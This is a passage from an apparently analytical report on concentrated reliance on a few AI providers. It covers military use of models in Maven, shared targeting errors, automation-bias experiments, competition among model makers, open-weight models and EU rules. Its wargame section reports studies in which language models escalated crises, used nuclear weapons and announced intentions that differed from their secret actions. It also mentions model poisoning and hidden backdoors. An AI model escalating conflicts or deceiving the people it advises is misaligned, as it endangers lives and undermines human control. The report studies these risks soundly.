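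The military could also come to depend on OpenAI as it did on Anthropic. If most Maven users prefer ChatGPT, as Michael suggested, Palantir's engineers will write their prompts for it and analysts will learn its quirks. Grok might then remain available but go largely untested in daily work. The Pentagon could check for this by publishing, or at least recording, what share of requests each model handles and how often units complete an exercise using their second-choice model.

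### An earlier supplier, the allies and China

The Pentagon had already lost one AI supplier from the same programme. Google was an early partner in Project Maven, which began in 2017, but withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir soon took over its contract. Google's work was only about a year old, so the military had built much less around it than it later built around Claude. Google also chose to leave, whereas the Pentagon expelled Anthropic in 2026 even though the company wanted to stay. Google is now back among the eight companies in the May agreements, which suggests that a company's current willingness to do military work does not reliably predict its position several years later.

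America's allies depend on some of the same companies. NATO members use Maven under licence from Palantir, which exposes them to Palantir's decisions and outages, and perhaps to decisions in Washington about which models the software may contain. The export-control order in June showed how suddenly the US government can cut off foreign users of an American model. It is unclear whether the allies' versions of Maven used Claude, or whether allied forces had any say when the Pentagon replaced it.

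Much less is known about the Chinese military's reliance on particular models. Layton writes that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu AI and Huawei-linked infrastructure are becoming part of China's military systems, for uses including surveillance, target recognition, war games and command. This suggests a broader base than the Pentagon had in early 2026. But Layton's article is an opinion piece with no figures on how much the Chinese military uses each one, and the Pentagon also had contracts with several AI companies when only Claude was running on its classified networks.

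## Shared errors in targeting and crisis decisions

Armed forces usually require several people to agree before they attack, so that one person's mistake does not cause deaths. This protection weakens when all of those people rely on the same model.

### From sensor to strike

Suppose 12 lorries are carrying flour along a road at night, near where an army expects its enemy to move missiles. The army could mistake them for missile carriers, and the mistake could go uncorrected at every stage of its decision.

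| Stage | What happens | How the mistake enters or survives |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | A drone films the convoy, and image-recognition software marks the lorries as military | They resemble missile carriers in the software's training images |
| Summary | A language model combines this with radio intercepts and informants' reports | The summary omits that one informant was guessing |
| Recommendation | The model ranks the convoy as an urgent target and suggests a weapon | The ranking rests on the summary, not the original reports |
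| Approval | A commander and a lawyer read the recommendation | Neither looks at the film or the reports |
| Action and assessment | An aircraft attacks, and the model describes the film of the strike | The description calls the burning lorries destroyed missile carriers |

The summary is probably the weakest point, because every later stage depends on it and few people reread the material behind it. A model that tends to drop caveats can spoil reports in every headquarters that uses it, while an analyst who overlooks one spoils a single report. If the army records the strike as a success at the final stage, the mistake can stay hidden, and staff have more reason to trust the model next time.

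A flaw in the language model does not necessarily affect every stage of targeting. In Maven, other programs recognise the objects in images, so an analyst could still discover a mistake in the model's summary by watching the footage. She would need time to watch it and a reason to doubt the summary.

### When agreement adds no evidence

When several offices, or several stages of a decision, use the same model, they can repeat its error and appear to confirm one another. Suppose a convoy is equally likely to be military or civilian, and three offices each classify such convoys correctly 90% of the time. If the offices make independent mistakes and all three call the convoy military, the chance that it is civilian is one in 730. If they all rely on one model and always give the same answer, the chance is one in ten, even though the commander sees the same three matching reports.

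The offices can also pass the error to each other. If the intelligence office saves its summary in a shared database, the targeting office's model may retrieve and cite it as another source. An allied headquarters might then repeat the claim, which would look to the commander like confirmation from another country.

Listing the original source of each claim would let the commander see that three reports rest on one informant. It would also help to have one office always work from the film and the original reports without seeing the model's summary. Working this way is slower, so commanders may be tempted to drop it in a crisis, when they need it most.

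### Speed and volume

In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly took minutes to give senior American commanders information that used to take hours or days (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). If ten officers had been on duty at all times to approve the 1,000 or so strikes of the first 24 hours, each would have had about 14 minutes per target, compared with almost two and a half hours at the earlier pace, which was about a tenth as fast. The real figures are unknown, and planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war began.

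More wrong strikes also get through when a system recommends more targets. If 2% of recommendations are wrong and officers catch half of the mistakes, 1,000 recommendations a day lead to ten wrong strikes, compared with one for 100 recommendations. Faster analysis could instead give officers more time to check each target, but only if commanders don't use all the time saved to attack more targets.

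Israel's use of AI in Gaza shows how hard it is to find out what such checks involve. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that error-prone systems such as Lavender, which searched for suspected combatants, contributed to a high civilian death toll. Lavender is not a foundation model, but they see it as a precedent for how armies might use one. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that officers had only seconds to review each target were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders chose to accept. Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, a single decision about how much uncertainty to accept affected a very large number of targets.

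### How far people follow the machine

Misplaced reliance on automation long predates foundation models. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The crews' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made this worse. Such a habit is also a shared weakness, since it can affect every crew that learns it.

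Horowitz and Kahn tested reliance on AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Some of these changes were correct, because some of the advice was right. Still, the pattern suggests that people rely on AI most when they know a little about it, and many of the three million people with access to the Pentagon's chatbot portal may be at that level. People who had done badly in practice rounds also changed their answers more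 often, so soldiers who lose the skill of identifying aircraft unaided may depend more on the advice.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where looking carefully at the picture would reveal the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, after adjustment.

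This is encouraging evidence that military education may help, but the study can't isolate its effect because the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and knew more about AI. They were also students identifying aircraft in a survey, and officers in a war may behave differently. Most importantly, the cadets could check the advice against a picture, while a commander who has only the model's summary has nothing comparable to check it against.

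The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. This is sensible if the testing was good. But if every headquarters uses a model approved through the same tests, and those tests missed a flaw, well-trained officers everywhere have the same misplaced reason to trust it. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with less consistent ones. If a shared model is nearly always right, officers could therefore find it especially hard to challenge when it is wrong.

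### What models do in simulated crises

Targeting errors are usually factual, such as misidentifying what a lorry is carrying. In a crisis, a model might get the facts right and still give every adviser the same bad advice on how to respond. Researchers have used wargames, which are simulated conflicts with set rules, to look for such tendencies in models.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight fictional nations interacting over 14 days, with the same language model making every nation's decisions. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, ran each combination ten times, and scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

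All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. Their military strength grew in every scenario, including a neutral one in which nobody had attacked. GPT-3.5's average escalation score in that scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Most of the other increases from start to end were not statistically significant.

The choice of model mattered more than the scenario. GPT-3.5's average score was between 17 and 22 in all three scenarios, while Claude 2.0's was between 3 and 7. Nuclear strikes were very rare, except with a version of GPT-4 that had no safety training, where they made up about 7% of actions.

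Those models are now long out of date, but more recent ones have also escalated in simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. Every turn, each side forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

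At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

Deadlines seemed to change behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 lost all its decisive contests against other models in open-ended scenarios, but won 75% of its games with a deadline. Its typical peak escalation also rose, from raising nuclear alerts to threatening strategic nuclear strikes. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effects of other features of each scenario. The results still suggest that a ministry could test a model in a slow crisis, find it cautious, and get very different advice when time was short.

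The game's rules account for some of the aggression. A side generally gained territory by choosing a more escalatory action than its opponent, and territory decided the winner, so refusing to concede was partly sensible play. To represent accidents, the simulation also sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. Two of the three moves to all-out nuclear war happened this way, and Gemini chose the third deliberately.

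### How models compare with human experts

Neither of those studies included human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with teams simulated by three OpenAI models. Both the human and simulated teams played American advisers in a crisis near Taiwan, in which an AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia.

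Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend increasing defence production, which resembles the arms build-up that Rivera and colleagues found. But the models also more strongly preferred to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not more aggressive in every respect. The game had no correct answers, so differing from the experts was not necessarily a mistake.

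Small changes to the instructions had odd effects. Adding the president's priorities, which were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. The two newer models didn't fire more often, but they became less likely to choose the option of holding fire unless fired upon. Models also generally made more aggressive choices when told to simulate a discussion before deciding.

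In those simulated discussions, the advisers rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model to make them argue. Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist, or every one as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the decisions. A headquarters that asks one model to play the intelligence officer, the lawyer and the sceptic may therefore get the same opinion three times and mistake it for confirmation. But newer models may play roles better, and assigning roles did reduce the correlation between copies in the betting experiment described earlier.

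Together, the three studies suggest that models may share a tendency to build up arms and a reluctance to de-escalate, though to very different degrees. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from international relations research, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down. Nobody has tested that explanation.

These simulations are more useful for finding weaknesses in a model than for estimating the chance of war, and they do not predict what commanders would do with a model's advice. In the two games without human players, the models made the decisions themselves. A real leader can reject a recommendation, telephone the other side or wait for more information, and has to live with the consequences. The researchers also chose the goals, available actions and rules, all of which affected the outcome.

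### If opponents use similar models

Rival armed forces could end up with similar models without buying from the same company, because developers train on much of the same data. How this would affect a crisis is still debated, since no experiment has compared many otherwise identical crises in which the rivals use similar models in some and different models in others.

If both sides used similar models, each might become more predictable to the other. A government could ask its own model how the enemy's advisers were likely to interpret a troop movement, and avoid movements that looked like preparations for an attack. Different models can mispredict each other. In one of Payne's games, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the last turn because GPT-5.2 had been restrained until then, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. Similar models might make fewer mistakes of this kind. Predictability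 would also help an aggressor, who could revise an attack plan and test it on the model until the model rated the preparations harmless.

Rivals that use similar models may both misread the same event. Suppose a merchant ship explodes by accident in disputed waters, and each side's model has a 1% chance of blaming the other side. If the models err independently, the chance that both make this mistake is one in 10,000. If they always err together, it is one in 100, but the chance that at least one side makes the mistake falls from about 2% to 1%. Similar models would be safer if one false accusation were enough to start a war, but more dangerous if war usually required both sides to be wrong.

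The closest evidence is the three games in which Payne had a model play itself. The Claude game ended after seven turns of rapid escalation, and the Gemini game after nine. The GPT-5.2 game lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts. The effect of both sides using the same model may therefore depend on the model, but one game per model is far too little to establish this. Rivera and colleagues gave all eight nations the same model in every run, so their study can't show whether a mix of models would have escalated less.

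### The case for military use and the safety objection

Advocates of military AI can point out that people also make terrible mistakes under pressure. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger jet. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. A military that refuses good automated advice may kill people whom the advice would have saved. Lamparth and colleagues urge caution but acknowledge that models could let governments rehearse far more crises than human wargames allow and look for ways to avoid accidental escalation.

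Khlaaf and colleagues reply that a fast system must still be proven fit for its purpose. They point to the lack of traceability described earlier and to a defence contractor that has advertised automatic targeting reports based on public sources, which often contain false information. They also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use. Separate military models would not fully answer their objection, because they expect those models to make errors too.

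In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and West argue that AI should have to meet the risk limits that already apply to other military systems. One example is MIL-STD-882, a Pentagon standard for eliminating hazards where possible and reducing the rest to an acceptable level. They reject average human performance as the test because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do.

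Their argument is strongest for a shared model, which could make fewer mistakes than the average analyst but repeat the same mistake in every headquarters. An average error rate would not show this. Comparing the model with people is still useful for deciding whether an army is better off with it, as the Vincennes case suggests.

It would be hard to show that a strict limit had been met, because ruling out very rare errors takes an impractical number of test cases, as with the pairs of hospital models. Any test result would also become much less useful as soon as the enemy changed its vehicles or tactics.

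### The US–China understanding of November 2026

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he also described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That rule could allow a machine to launch smaller attacks by itself.

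VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from China's state news agency, in which Xi proposed working together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it.

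An earlier understanding was narrower but better documented. In November 2024, the White House said in a written statement that Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary made the same point.

Even a binding rule on human involvement would do little about a shared error unless it also covered what the human must check. A commander who approved the attack on the flour convoy after reading only the model's summary would still have been involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate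 or prolong a war.

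## What competition protects against

If several companies sell models of similar quality, a hospital or ministry can switch away from one that raises its prices or serves it poorly. Competition protects buyers best against a single company's decisions, and much less against mistakes that all the models make or failures in equipment that rival companies share.

### Why few companies build the leading models

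A company has to spend billions of dollars developing a leading model before it can sell any answers, but each answer then costs little to produce. Its average cost therefore falls as it sells more, which economists call economies of scale. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models and only $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

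Suppose a smaller competitor must also spend $9.7 billion in six months to keep its models as good as Anthropic's, and that each answer costs it the same to produce. Count everything Anthropic sold in those six months as one unit. A company that sells q units then has an average cost, in billions of dollars per unit, of

Average cost = 9.7/q + 2.4

| Units sold (q) | Total cost | Average cost per unit | Compared with Anthropic |
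|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $9.9 billion | $99.4 billion | 8.2 times |
| 0.5 | $10.9 billion | $21.8 billion | 1.8 times |
| 1 | $12.1 billion | $12.1 billion | Same |
| 2 | $14.5 billion | $7.3 billion | 0.6 times |

The example leaves out salaries and sales costs. It also treats development spending as fixed, but a smaller company could spend less and sell a weaker model. Many do, which is why Vipra and Korinek expected few companies at the frontier and much stronger competition behind it.

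The smaller company's disadvantage shrinks as the market grows. If both companies sold ten times as much and development costs stayed the same, a rival half Anthropic's size would pay only 29% more per answer. But development costs have been rising fast. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that spending on computing power for leading models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. The number of companies that can survive depends on whether sales or development costs grow faster, and they thought this was unclear.

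Large companies also benefit from economies of scope, because one model can draft medical notes, check code and plan holidays. A company that sells to all these markets can spread its development costs over more customers than one that serves only hospitals.

Even a rich newcomer has trouble getting chips, data and staff. One estimate from early 2024 put Nvidia's share of the market for specialised data-centre chips at 98%. Google and Meta can train models on material from their own services, such as YouTube and Instagram, while 79% of US news sites had blocked the program OpenAI uses to collect web pages. Few people know how to build leading models, so a new company often has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders.

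### From one clear leader to a close race

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as clearly ahead in the market. They argued that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could.

A year later, the same two economists found "fierce competition". Fourteen companies had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. On a leaderboard that ranks models by users' comparisons of their answers, the top model had only about a 52% chance of beating the second. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit.

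Competition was still close in late 2026. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment records from customers of Ramp, a US company that handles business expenses. In October, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. The average price of a given amount of text fell by 21% in a month, though customers moving to cheaper models may explain some of the fall. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses, but the figures show that OpenAI's early lead was not permanent.

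The competition is still among very few companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that a survey of 100 executives at large companies concluded the market was consolidating into an oligopoly. The venture capital firm behind the survey has invested in OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about the survey's market share figures but probably not about that conclusion.

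One company could also come to dominate the market again. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms went through years of costly competition before most rivals gave up and the survivors raised their profits. In AI, the company with the best model can also use it to develop the next one faster. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If one company gets far enough ahead this way, buyers could quickly lose the choice they have now.

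### Leaving is easier than switching

Buyers currently have a lot of bargaining power. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice, while the company has promised at least $475 billion for future computing power. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* cites businesses saying that customers have the stronger position in contract negotiations with OpenAI and Anthropic.

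However, ending a contract is much easier than moving the work to another model. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system in the previous year. Within that group, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% who said it took more than a month, while 13% said it took almost no effort.

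In 45% of cases where a company switched models, performance fell, the company had to rebuild part of the application, or it went back to the old model, according to Playtech's *schimbarea unui model AI nu se face cu un singur click*, an account of the same survey.

Most of these companies presumably chose to switch while their old model still worked. Some may have moved to a newer version from the same provider, and adopting a different company's model could take longer. Ramp's economists think switching is getting easier, but even a few weeks would be too slow for a hospital that had just lost its model.

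Buyers may also become less free to switch suppliers. Anthropic increasingly offers large customers discounts for signing non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. A hospital that signs one saves money but has less reason to give a second supplier enough work to keep it ready as a backup.

### What rival companies share

Competing providers can depend on the same equipment, which may be why Claude and Grok failed at the same time in September. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power under terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

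Amazon and Google are even more closely tied to Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) describes them as investors in Anthropic, suppliers of its computing power and direct rivals. They also handled 47% of its sales in 2025. Anthropic warned investors that its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing power. For example, a cloud company might prioritize its own model when computing power is short.

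Shared ownership could also weaken competition, though less visibly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicts that most institutional investors, such as pension funds, will own shares in all the big AI companies. An investor who owns both Anthropic and Google gains little when one takes customers from the other. Ownership does not always bring control, though. Anthropic's non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so these partners probably have more influence through their computing contracts than through their shares.

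If one company withdraws its model, a competitor has a strong incentive to take over the customer. But the competitor may be unable to do so if the same government restricts both companies, as the US government could with the leading American providers.

Competition also creates a risk, because a price war could bankrupt a provider. Anthropic has committed to spend as much as $750 billion on computing, including chip leases, and it must pay much of this even if customers leave. According to Mowshowitz, the company has $131 billion on hand and had a positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, so bankruptcy doesn't look imminent. But the more hospitals and ministries depend on a provider, the harder it is for a government to let it fail. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by the US think tank CNAS, warns that a provider that became "too big to fail" could erode the government's power to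 protect national security.

### Errors and tampering in an open market

Buyers who are free to choose may all choose the same model. The market was more competitive in March 2026 than it had been in 2023. Yet that month, Anthropic received more than 73% of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had split this spending evenly.

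Buying models from several companies wouldn't ensure that their errors are independent, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Competition gives developers little reason to change this. A developer wins customers by raising its model's average score. A model whose mistakes differed from those of its rivals would be a better check on them, but few buyers measure this, so few would pay for it.

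More providers would limit how far tampering can spread. In the earlier example, 200 hospitals used one provider, and attackers had a 0.1% chance of corrupting its model in a given year. If four providers served 50 hospitals each, with the same risk each and no connection between the attacks, the average number of affected hospitals would stay at 0.2 a year. The chance that attackers reach any hospitals would rise to about 0.4%, but a successful attack would usually reach 50 hospitals instead of 200. The chance that attackers corrupt all four models in the same year would be one in a trillion.

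This trade-off is worthwhile if the other 150 hospitals can take patients from the affected ones. But smaller providers may have weaker security, which would raise the average. If all four providers trained on the same poisoned text, one attack could compromise them all, and much of the benefit would disappear.

### Does rivalry make models safer?

Rivalry can push companies to release models before testing them properly. Korinek and Vipra note that in 2024 OpenAI released an update within a week of losing first place on the leaderboard to Google, and suggest the timing was not a coincidence. This is evidence that competitors influence release dates, but not that OpenAI skipped any tests. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's 2026 filing as a refusal to slow the development of leading models unless the whole industry does. One would expect this position if each company fears falling behind.

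A dominant company may have more reason to prevent accidents, because it bears more of the cost. Suppose an AI accident harms patients, frightens customers away from every provider, and costs the industry $10 billion in sales. A company with 80% of the market would lose about $8 billion, and one with 20% would lose about $2 billion, so the larger company could justify spending more on prevention. Neither would pay for the harm to patients, though, unless the law required it.

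The main objection to a dominant company is that its unhappy customers have nowhere else to go. Vipra and Korinek add that such a company could use its profits to develop more powerful, and possibly more dangerous, models faster. It would also have more money and more reason to lobby against strict rules. A monopoly could be safer than a race if a responsible company held it, but customers would have little influence over whether the company stayed responsible.

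How much competition improves safety depends on which customers the companies compete for. CNAS expects governments and businesses to demand more safety than consumers, who often can't judge it. But even a demanding customer, such as a hospital, can reward only what it can observe, so competition does little to protect against hidden tampering.

### Antitrust action and common standards

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek proposed that competition authorities keep the market contestable, meaning that new companies can realistically enter it, so that even a dominant provider has to worry about losing customers. They also proposed that regulators treat the most important providers somewhat like electricity companies, with standards for safety and reliability and a duty to serve similar customers on similar terms. These proposals can conflict, because complying with rules is another fixed cost that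 large companies can bear more easily.

Merger control is the most familiar way to keep a market open to new competitors, but companies can sometimes avoid it. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its founders, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Microsoft gained much of what an acquisition would have given it, and Inflection effectively stopped competing as an independent developer. Korinek and Vipra want authorities to examine such deals, along with exclusive contracts between cloud companies and model developers.

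Vipra and Korinek's stronger proposals would limit vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. A government might stop cloud companies from investing in model developers. This would reduce some of the conflicts of interest between Anthropic and its suppliers, but would not give Anthropic its own data centres. Limits that go too far could also stop Google from designing its own AI chips, which make its models less dependent on Nvidia and therefore more useful as a backup.

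As a last resort, the two economists would break companies up, as the US did with the telephone company AT&T. They would divide a company by function, such as by separating research from commercial products. Splitting a provider into two competitors would do little about shared errors at first, because both would start with the same model. Antitrust cases also take years, so they could shape the market in the 2030s but would not help in an emergency next month.

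Interoperability, which lets customers use different products in the same way, could help sooner. Korinek and Vipra propose common standards for the connections between models and other software. But Marshall's survey suggests that this would solve only part of the problem. Many companies can already change models with one line of code, but then spend weeks making the application work properly with the new model. A hospital would probably gain more from owning its instructions and test cases in a form that any supplier could use. Tools that route requests between models can also become single points of failure, so the hospital needs a way to bypass them.

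### Several suppliers, or a public one

A contract with a second supplier immediately improves a buyer's bargaining position, as the Pentagon's new contracts probably have done. But it provides a working fallback only if the buyer keeps testing the second model. The buyer could do this by sending that model a tenth of its routine requests, though it may then lose a volume discount from the main supplier.

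A publicly owned model would protect against a different problem, a company that withdraws its product or goes bankrupt. But a government would have to pay almost $20 billion a year to match Anthropic's development spending, and would probably have far fewer users to share the cost. A cheaper model that handled only essential tasks would be a more realistic public fallback.

Public ownership would also give politicians control over who can use the model. A ministry might welcome this at home, but an ally that used the model would still depend on a foreign government. If every public service adopted it, they would all share its errors. Korinek and Vipra suggest more modest public help, such as open training datasets and funding for university researchers, which would make it easier for several developers to compete.

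### Open-weight models

A downloaded open-weight model can keep working through outages and cut-offs, and it gives buyers more control over maintenance than a contract for a closed model does. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) makes this case for the US military. Several contractors could compete to maintain and retrain an open-weight model, whereas usually only the developer can alter a closed one. CSIS compares buying an open-weight model to buying an aircraft with its technical documents. The US Army once rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower than the winning bid because it did not fully meet the requirements for such documents.

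An open model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Suppose a hospital needs ten chips in its busiest hour but uses only two on average. It must pay for all ten, while a large provider can use idle chips to serve other customers. The hospital also needs staff to secure and update the system. If it pays the developer to host the model instead, it avoids this work but loses most of the protection an open model offers. Vipra and Korinek noted that some open models were easy to use only with the developer's hosting.

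The best open-weight models have generally been weaker than the best closed ones, though the gap varies by task. In September 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 had about a 43% chance of beating OpenAI's top model on the leaderboard. Marks (2026), in *there's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*, writes that the Chinese model Kimi K3 now rivals the leading American models at one kind of programming. A Western ministry that adopts a Chinese open-weight model can stop Beijing from switching it off but can't easily rule out a hidden backdoor.

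The main argument against releasing powerful open-weight models is that skilled users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. CSIS found the evidence of extra danger inconclusive in 2024, citing exercises in which teams with a language model were no better at planning biological attacks than teams without one. That evidence is now old, and CNAS notes that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because the model had found so many previously unknown software vulnerabilities. If a developer released the weights of such a model, attackers could use it without monitoring.

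People on both sides of this debate have money at stake. Meta could afford to give Llama away because it earns its money from advertising, and because Llama's first version was too weak to compete as a paid product. Nvidia sells chips to organisations that run their own models. Providers of closed models benefit if rules make open release difficult, and Marks, a retired general, accuses Anthropic of seeking such rules to protect its position. His article is an opinion piece and does not test whether open models make forces more resilient.

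A hospital can choose a fallback without settling this debate, because downloading a model that is already public adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse.

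## What regulation and procurement rules protect against

Governments could require protections that competition gives companies little reason to provide. But under most of their rules so far, officials examine one model or product at a time. Finance is the main exception, because supervisors there also look at how many firms depend on the same supplier.

| What officials examine | Rule | Routes it covers | Status on 5 December 2026 |
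|---|---|---|---|
| The model | EU AI Act, duties for the largest models | Tampering, some errors | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| The model | US voluntary evaluation framework | Some errors and tampering, if companies take part | Voluntary; the president ordered it in June 2026 |
| The model | FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts (US) | Some errors and tampering | Bills |
| The model | SAFE AI Act (US) | Some errors and tampering | Discussion draft |
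| The individual use | EU AI Act, duties for high-risk uses | Errors, tampering, some outages | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| The individual use | Medical-device approval | Errors | In force |
| The supplier | US guidance against lock-in | Withdrawn access, in part | In force |
| The supplier | Banks and Gillibrand bill (US) | Tampering, some outages | Bill |
| Dependence across a sector | EU Digital Operational Resilience Act, for finance | Mainly outages | In force |
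| Dependence across a sector | UK regime for critical third parties, for finance | Mainly outages | In force, with the first four suppliers since July 2026 |

### The EU's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Under the current text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a model is presumed to pose this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

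In making such a decision, the Commission weighs a model's reach alongside factors such as its size, training data and tested abilities. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. This presumption counts towards designation but does not make it automatic. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end users.

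A count of users is a poor measure of critical dependence, because a model that helps 10,000 florists write advertisements meets the threshold while one that 200 hospitals use for triage does not. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed that companies report each model's number of users every month. They warned that counting direct customers can understate reach, since one customer may build the model into a product with many users.

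Röttger and colleagues were mainly concerned about biased chatbots gradually changing what millions of people believe. They judged that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. But their study excluded models in critical settings such as healthcare and infrastructure, so that judgement offers little reassurance about the 200 hospitals.

The provider of a model in the systemic-risk class must test it, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The security duty directly addresses tampering, and the tests may uncover some errors. None of these duties expressly requires a provider to keep its service running or to warn customers before withdrawing it.

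The duty to report serious incidents also may not cover temporary outages. An incident is serious if it leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of fundamental rights; or "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. If dispatch software failed across a country for six hours and then came back, the outage might not count unless someone could link it to a death or injury.

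The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). The Office prefers to start with technical talks.

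The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of large-scale harms: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The legal definition of systemic risk also includes harm to public health that can spread at scale, so it may cover one model's errors in many hospitals. But the Commission's examples do not include such errors, and its officials will probably give them less attention.

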